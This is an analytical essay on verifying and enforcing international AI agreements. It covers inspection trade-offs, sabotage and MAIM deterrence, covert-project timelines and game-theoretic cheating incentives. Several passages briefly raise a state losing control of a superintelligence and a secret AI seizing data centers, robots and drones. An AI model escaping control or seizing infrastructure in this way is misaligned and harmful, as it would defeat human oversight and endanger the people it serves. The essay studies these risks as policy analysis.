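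### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Inspectors who check compliance also learn other things, which Coe and Vaynman argue an enemy could use in a later crisis or war. Daley describes a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that shows why this problem is worse for some technologies. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so a satellite can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector may have to examine a company's trade secrets to find out which one it is making.

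AI data centers fall between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, run permitted research and analyze intelligence. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilize its chips and which sites did military work. A rival considering sabotage could also use a list of data centers to choose targets.

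Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. AI can combine compliance reports with power use, satellite images and job advertisements to work out what a laboratory is developing. A state does not know what future AI might learn from the data it provides now, so it assumes the worst and provides less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in other countries use to demand more intrusive inspections. Those demands increase the original fear of spying.

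Harack and colleagues think technology could ease this conflict. States could install verification-only devices in data centers and send the results to a jointly checked facility. The facility would report whether a rule had been broken without revealing the underlying data. Daley replies that researchers have so far reduced unwanted disclosure only in six narrow tasks, not in a whole inspection system that a hostile state is trying to exploit.

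Daley's argument shows that better monitoring could backfire, but not that it usually would. States accepted some intrusion in past agreements when they valued the assurance more than the secrets they exposed. If a hidden AI project could become decisive, states in an AI agreement would value that assurance more, but they would also have more to lose if inspectors stole a model or its algorithms.

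### What rivals could do after a discovery

Rivals would first have to agree that a violation had happened. Iklé wanted evidence that would strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Without it, even allies may not be convinced. Roberts gives the example of the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many friendly governments concluded that they could not trust American evidence. An unexplained electrical load or a gap in chip records would be even easier to dispute.

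| Response | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resume their own AI development | Rivals could use their far larger stock of chips to stay ahead | It ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure |
| Steal or copy the cheater's model | The cheater's lead would disappear almost at once | Rivals must find and reach a closely guarded model |
| Impose sanctions | The cheater would pay a price and struggle to replace worn-out chips | They do little to a project that already has its chips |
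| Sabotage the project | The project would lose time, and perhaps its chips | Rivals must know where it is, and the cheater might retaliate |

For AI, Iklé's restorative response means resuming development, and it suits AI better than one might expect. The covert project in the Plan A scenario has about 1/200 as many chips as its rivals had been using for research. If the rivals discover the project early enough, they can return those chips to research and overtake it. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan leaves a great deal of computing power as "dry tinder" that developers could redirect if the rules collapse. That computing power makes a collapse more dangerous, but also makes the threat to respond more credible.

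Stealing the model could put rivals far ahead, not just restore the balance, because they would have both the cheater's best model and many more chips to run it on. They would have to steal the model's weights, since a hidden model has no customers and rivals couldn't get the answers they would need for distillation, a cheaper method in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In testimony to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, Mahmood described OpenAI's accusation that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used distillation to copy American models.

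Sanctions work more slowly. Iklé expected them to restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and a state that hoped to dominate the world would be adventurous. Still, Roberts notes that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the decisions Washington wanted. But a covert AI project already has its chips. In RAND's simulations, even a strong policy of denying the leader chips and data centers usually failed if it began late in an intelligence explosion.

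### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence. Because every state expects this, none would gain by trying to build one.

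Hendrycks and colleagues outline how states would escalate from spying to secretly interfering with a project, then to openly attacking its computers or power supply. If that failed, states might bomb data centers or threaten other targets, though the paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. Burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

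The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium without verification, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. But it argues that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would let rivals tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and leave the ordinary services alone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence by sabotage requires clear limits that other states can monitor, the ability to disrupt a project that crosses them, and a credible willingness to do so. It warns that governments are slow and may not develop the necessary methods in time.

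AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of AI progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model it had trained for much less money than its American competitors had spent on theirs. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at many laboratories at once. A state might miss a breakthrough, or it might see a rival buy chips for a cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Because each side would know that the other might make this mistake, both would have a reason to strike first.

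An agreement could solve part of this problem by requiring states to declare all large clusters of AI chips. An undeclared cluster would then be a violation whatever it was computing, so rivals would not have to judge how close it was to superintelligence before they acted. They would also be less likely to attack a legitimate data center by mistake.

But a covert project would in some ways be harder to sabotage than the one Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, which is so large that any satellite could see it. Rivals cannot attack a hidden project until they find it, and they may find only some of its sites. Destroying its chips would not destroy every copy of its model. Sabotage can also cause a shorter delay than its planners hope. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment program, but Iran still had enough highly enriched uranium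 for several weapons in 2025.

Rivals might also be unwilling to attack a cheater that has nuclear weapons, since an air strike would risk nuclear retaliation. A secret cyberattack is less risky, so they would probably try that first. MAIM could therefore plausibly make a state hesitate before cheating, but like every other response, it works only if rivals discover the cheating in time.

### How much time would rivals have?

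Rivals respond in time if they can detect the cheating, decide what to do and carry out their response before the cheater reaches superintelligence. By the earlier estimate, a covert project with 500,000 H100e that improves its software efficiency 1.5-fold a year would need about 11 years to get there, if an open race was a year from superintelligence when the agreement began.

Suppose rivals discover the cheating after two years, which is Parshall's target. Parshall chose that period because, under a strict agreement, a training run longer than about two years is not worth starting, since a later run with better hardware and methods would overtake it. That limit assumes that algorithms improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%. At the current rates Parshall gives, threefold a year for algorithms and 1.37-fold for hardware, the same formula gives a limit of less than nine months.

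Suppose also that rivals take six months to confirm the violation and decide what to do, then resume research with 100 million H100e. They need a year to finish the work that remained when the agreement began. They therefore reach superintelligence 3.5 years after the project started, more than seven years before the cheater. But if the cheater's software improves sixfold a year, the cheater finishes in 3.3 years, about two months before them.

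The table shows how late rivals could discover the project, in years after it starts, and still finish first. It again allows six months for the decision. The smaller project has 100,000 H100e, which Koopmanschap and Barten say is the largest amount that inspectors could not rule out.

| Time left in the open race when the agreement began | Hidden computing power | Software improves 1.5-fold a year | Software improves 6-fold a year |
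|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500,000 H100e | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 100,000 H100e | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 months | 500,000 H100e | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 100,000 H100e | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 month | 500,000 H100e | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 100,000 H100e | 8.2 | 2.2 |

If the cheater's software improved at the slower rate, rivals would have at least four years to find the project. That would have been long enough to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden for longer than any period in the table. At the faster rate, rivals would have less than three years in every case. Limiting the cheater to 100,000 H100e would give them about four more years at the slower rate, but less than one more year at the faster rate.

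These figures leave out several things that could help or hurt the rivals. They would have less time if the cheater's progress accelerated by itself. They would have more if the cheater still had to build weapons after reaching superintelligence, though it could use a model for cyberattacks almost at once. Sabotage could be quicker than research. If sabotage took three months to prepare, rivals facing the larger project in the one-year case could discover the project as late as 2.5 years in, instead of 1.8, at the faster rate and still respond in time. Rivals who resumed the race to avoid losing to the cheater would have to take the risks that had led them to sign the agreement.

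A fast project would also look less threatening than it was. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, the larger project in the one-year case would have done only about 10% of the necessary research, although more than 60% of its time would have passed. When it had done half the research, it would be less than five months from finishing. Governments that waited for proof of danger would probably act too late.

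Rivals may take more than six months to decide. More than six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet promise to dismantle it. The United States was waiting for Soviet consent, but rivals could resume their own research without the cheater's consent. Still, if they first spent six years negotiating with the cheater, then at the slower rate of improvement they would have to discover the larger project within about four years to respond in time. At the faster rate, the cheater would finish during the negotiations even if rivals discovered the project on its first day.

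## How do the terms of an agreement change the temptation to cheat?

How much a state gains by cheating depends partly on what the agreement still lets others do. If honest states may keep advancing their AI, a covert project must achieve much more to get ahead than if they have to stop. But honest states that keep advancing also own far more chips, and any of them could use those chips for forbidden research.

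### A near-total halt and a managed pace

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has drafted an agreement for a near-total halt to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

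The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A covert project with 100,000 of them would pass the higher limit in seven hours.

Plan A lets AI keep improving, mainly by adding chips, until it matches top human experts. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that, under the plan, companies in several countries reach similar levels and each side can destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapses. According to the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the people who proposed it have some sympathy for a full shutdown but think it would be hard to get and unstable over time.

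A halt makes some parts of cheating harder. *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that a ban on large-scale research leaves no new algorithms to leak, so a covert project would have to make its own discoveries. MIRI wants the halt to start before AI can automate AI research, which would leave a cheater with more to do than under Plan A.

But a halt also stops the honest states from advancing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. A covert project inside either country would have the same fixed level to reach. Scher and colleagues also concede that a halt would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, and end the American lead, all of which make compliance less attractive.

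### What 100,000 hidden chips would be worth

One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion wanted to go further than MIRI and have governments destroy a large share of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, then disperse the staff. If the agreement later collapsed, the participant expected that rebuilding the industry and training leading models would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement.

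Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it had a weakness. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. In his example, it is 2040 and talks about restarting AI have dragged on for years. The covert project is within a few years of automating AI research, and could have superintelligence a few years after that.

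The project is equally strong in both worlds, but the strength of its rivals differs. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, calculates that Plan A would multiply the world's computing power about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Starting from 200 million H100e, the total would reach 20 billion in 2033 and 2 trillion in 2040. A hidden stock of 100,000 would be one part in 200,000 of the total in 2033 and one part in 20 million in 2040, and much of the rest could run legal AI as good as top human experts.

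If an agreement had dismantled the industry, those 100,000 chips might be the largest stock anywhere. Rivals that discovered the project five years before it finished could not rebuild in time, so they would have to rely on force, theft or sanctions.

The participant was less worried. The participant thought governments that had blown up their own chip-making machines would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, which other states would then bomb. A secret superintelligence would also have to build robots, chips and drones almost from nothing, and others would see this. Under Plan A, by contrast, it could try to take over a few percent of the world's huge data centers, along with existing robots and drones.

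Both arguments can be right. Rivals that keep advancing make it harder for a cheater to build a superior AI, but they also build more machines that such an AI could seize.

| | MIRI's halt | Halt without a chip industry | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What honest states may do | Run existing models | Run whatever chips remain | Improve AI up to an agreed ceiling |
| New research a cheater could copy | Almost none | Almost none | Most new algorithms |
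| How rivals could resume research | Restart on monitored chips | Rebuild for 10 to 20 years | Use an enormous stock of chips at once |
| What a secret superintelligence could seize | Existing data centers | Very little | Vast data centers and many robots |

AI that an agreement permits could also help a cheater directly, since a model as good as a top expert can do AI research. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter counters that it would be very hard for a covert project to use these models unnoticed, because inspectors would monitor what people did with them. That protection depends on the monitoring, whereas under a halt no such models would exist.

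### Dry tinder

Davidson worries mainly about the chips that states declare, rather than the ones they hide. Plan A would hold back software just before AI took over AI research, while chips kept accumulating. If the deal then failed, developers would have far more computing power for an intelligence explosion than they had before the deal.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. A 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so it would take less than a day. The cheater could also use every published method that the agreement had banned.

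A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that some research takes time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't shorten it. To fit a year of progress into a day, a developer would have to find a way around nearly every such delay on the first attempt. Davidson's figures are therefore better read as upper limits on speed. But an explosion that took two months would still give rivals far less time than a slow covert project would.

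By the same rule of thumb, hidden chips matter less than declared ones. A project with 200 times less computing power would take about 40 times as long, though published algorithms would shorten that. In Plan A, China has about 20% of the world's computing power in 2040, which is 40 times the plan's median estimate of the share China could hide.

Plan A is designed to make these declared chips unusable for cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working unless the other side kept sending encrypted permission. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers.

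Forethought raises three doubts about this threat. Rivals might need days to detect the violation, by which time the explosion could be over. They might also fail to destroy the data centers quickly, because the cheater could have disabled the off switches or sent troops to defend the sites. Davidson most doubts that they would attack at all. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would protect the cheater, because a state that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own in return, and probably its chip factories and robots too.

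China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Each country would keep in storage, safe from destruction, as much computing power as it had before the deal. The United States would own 80% of that stock and China 8%, so destroying all computing power outside storage would cut China's total from about half of America's to a tenth.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan adds that states would lack a clear signal for when to act. Radar can show that an enemy has launched missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of threats and destruction. A state whose economy depended less on chips might use a pretext to destroy everyone's data centers and gain on a rival that needed them more. One of the plan's authors replied that a better procedure would be welcome, but that even the present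 plan would improve on no agreement.

Davidson leans toward the opposite design, at least at first, in which governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips available for a breakout. Governments could also change course more easily, since it is easier to build chips later than to destroy valuable ones. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. Developers could make leaked software less useful by favoring algorithms that work only at large scale and by tailoring their software to run badly on hidden hardware. Davidson remains unsure which design is safer. Allowing more legal chips would make a small covert project less threatening, but it would also make a large breakout faster.

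### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no terms would help, because China would sign an agreement in order to break it. Their best argument is that equal terms would restrain only the United States, because American law would make American companies mostly comply, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not.

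Differences in openness could make this worse, because an agreement that deters the government of an open country could still tempt the government of a closed one. As an invented example, suppose each insider has a 1% chance per year of exposing a covert project in the open country and a 0.2% chance in the closed one. If each project has 50 insiders and lasts five years, the chance of exposure is 92% in the open country and 39% in the closed one.

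Dodge and Hochberg add that China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They consider AI almost impossible to inspect, since the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. They also warn that cooperation can spread the technology it is meant to control. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program of 1953 shared civilian nuclear technology, and some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and talent without seeking China's consent.

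These are serious reasons to think that China would have an incentive and an opportunity to cheat. But the claim that Beijing "intends to cheat" is about a decision it has not yet had to make. Dodge and Hochberg offer no Chinese order, document or statement showing such a plan. They infer the intention from China's record on trade agreements and from the conduct of Germany under the Versailles Treaty and of the Soviet Union.

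Those two precedents show that states do cheat, but Germany benefited from secrecy mainly because the Allies let it rearm, and the Soviet Union seems to have gained little. Chip smuggling is also weak evidence of intent to cheat on an agreement, because Epoch AI's estimates concern violations of American export controls, which China never agreed to obey.

Being behind also gives China a reason to comply. If its cheating were discovered, the United States would start racing again, and China would lose the restraint that had helped it most. But China might not want an agreement at all. The critic of Plan A estimates that the United States leads in AI by about eight months, and thinks a confident China, already ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, may see no need for such an intrusive deal.

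Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to an agreement is to deny China chips and the tools to make them. This would require some of the same information as an agreement, though they say that nobody can usefully inspect or cap chips and electricity. If customs officers can track these goods well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use the same records. Denial has the advantage of needing no Chinese cooperation, but Dodge and Hochberg admit that current controls leak, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies will last only five to ten years.

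If a successful violation would bring a large enough gain, a cautious government should assume that a rival may cheat, and prepare for that even without proof of intent. But a violation might also destroy the state that commits it.

### A cheater that loses control

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they think it is more likely with an AI that gives a decisive advantage, because such an AI would have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop and test controls. Even an AI that stayed under control could threaten the government, since the few people in charge of it could use it in a coup.

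Secrecy would probably increase the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe in an open race. A covert project would have a small staff and no outside reviewers. It might save computing power by using banned models whose reasoning people cannot follow, and it would have a reason to hurry because inspectors might find it.

Whether these dangers deter cheating depends on the kind of game the two states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat, even though both would prefer that neither did. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

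| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A cheats** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to comply if the other does, and cheats only if it expects the other to cheat. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with these payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

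The two tables differ only in what a state gets for cheating a partner that complies, which is 15 in the first and 2 in the second. The risk of disaster can turn the first game into the second. Suppose successful cheating is worth 15, and losing control is worth 0, the same as being at a rival's mercy. If the probability of disaster is p, cheating a compliant partner is worth 15 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than the 10 for compliance once p exceeds one third. It falls to 2, the value in the second table, when p is about 87%.

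More generally, cheating a compliant partner stops paying when:

p > (value of success − value of compliance) / (value of success − value of disaster)

The next table shows this threshold for different values, with compliance still worth 10. The last two columns add a 50% chance that the cheater is caught before it finishes, in which case the agreement collapses into an open race worth 1.

| Value of successful cheating | Never caught, disaster worth 0 | Never caught, disaster worth −100 | 50% caught, disaster worth 0 | 50% caught, disaster worth −100 |
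|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33% | 4% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 30 | 67% | 15% | 37% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 45% | 81% | 41% |

A government that would gain little from cheating is easy to deter, but one that expects to dominate the world might accept a very high risk. Deterrence also depends on how likely and how bad the government thinks a disaster would be. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see about a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. In the first row, without detection, a 10% risk would deter a government that considers extinction much worse than defeat, but not one that considers them equally bad. A leader who thinks the risk is close to zero would not be deterred in either case.

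The terms of the agreement affect these thresholds by changing the value of compliance. If Plan A's economic growth and advanced legal AI raised that value from 10 to 14, cheating for a prize of 15 would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster were below 7%, instead of below 33%. A cheater would have more to gain under a halt that withheld those benefits.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors do not have to be perfect. With the payoffs in their table, a state should comply if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But that threshold depends on the risk that cheating ends in disaster. If the risk is 40%, cheating a compliant partner has a payoff of 9, and a state should comply only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply.

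They also show how suspicion of a rival can outweigh fear of AI. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build the superintelligence. A government that knows AI is dangerous will therefore keep to an agreement only if it also believes that its rival shares the fear and is acting on it.

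### If fear only lowers the limit

In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one participant said that two governments afraid of AI would set a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. Suppose that one step past the limit gives a cheater 3 points of advantage, takes 3 points from its rival, and adds a risk that takes 1 point from each. Together they lose 2 points, so they would agree to ban the step, but the cheater still gains 2. Another participant answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. That may be true, but they would then be complying out of honor rather than fear of AI.

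A lower limit can even make the first violation more tempting, because that violation looks safe. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, four times MIRI's limit. People have used R1 since January 2025, so a government that secretly repeated the training run would have little reason to fear the result. It would also gain little, since anyone could already use R1.

A cheater who wanted a larger gain would have to take more dangerous steps. If the expected harm from the added risk doubled with each step, from 1 point to 2 to 4, while each step still brought 3 points of advantage, a rational cheater would take two steps and stop. A lower limit would then work well, because the tempting violations would be small and inspectors would have more time to notice a state that kept going. But if the advantage also doubled with each step, from 3 points to 6 to 12, it would always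 exceed the expected harm, and the risk would never give the cheater a reason to stop.
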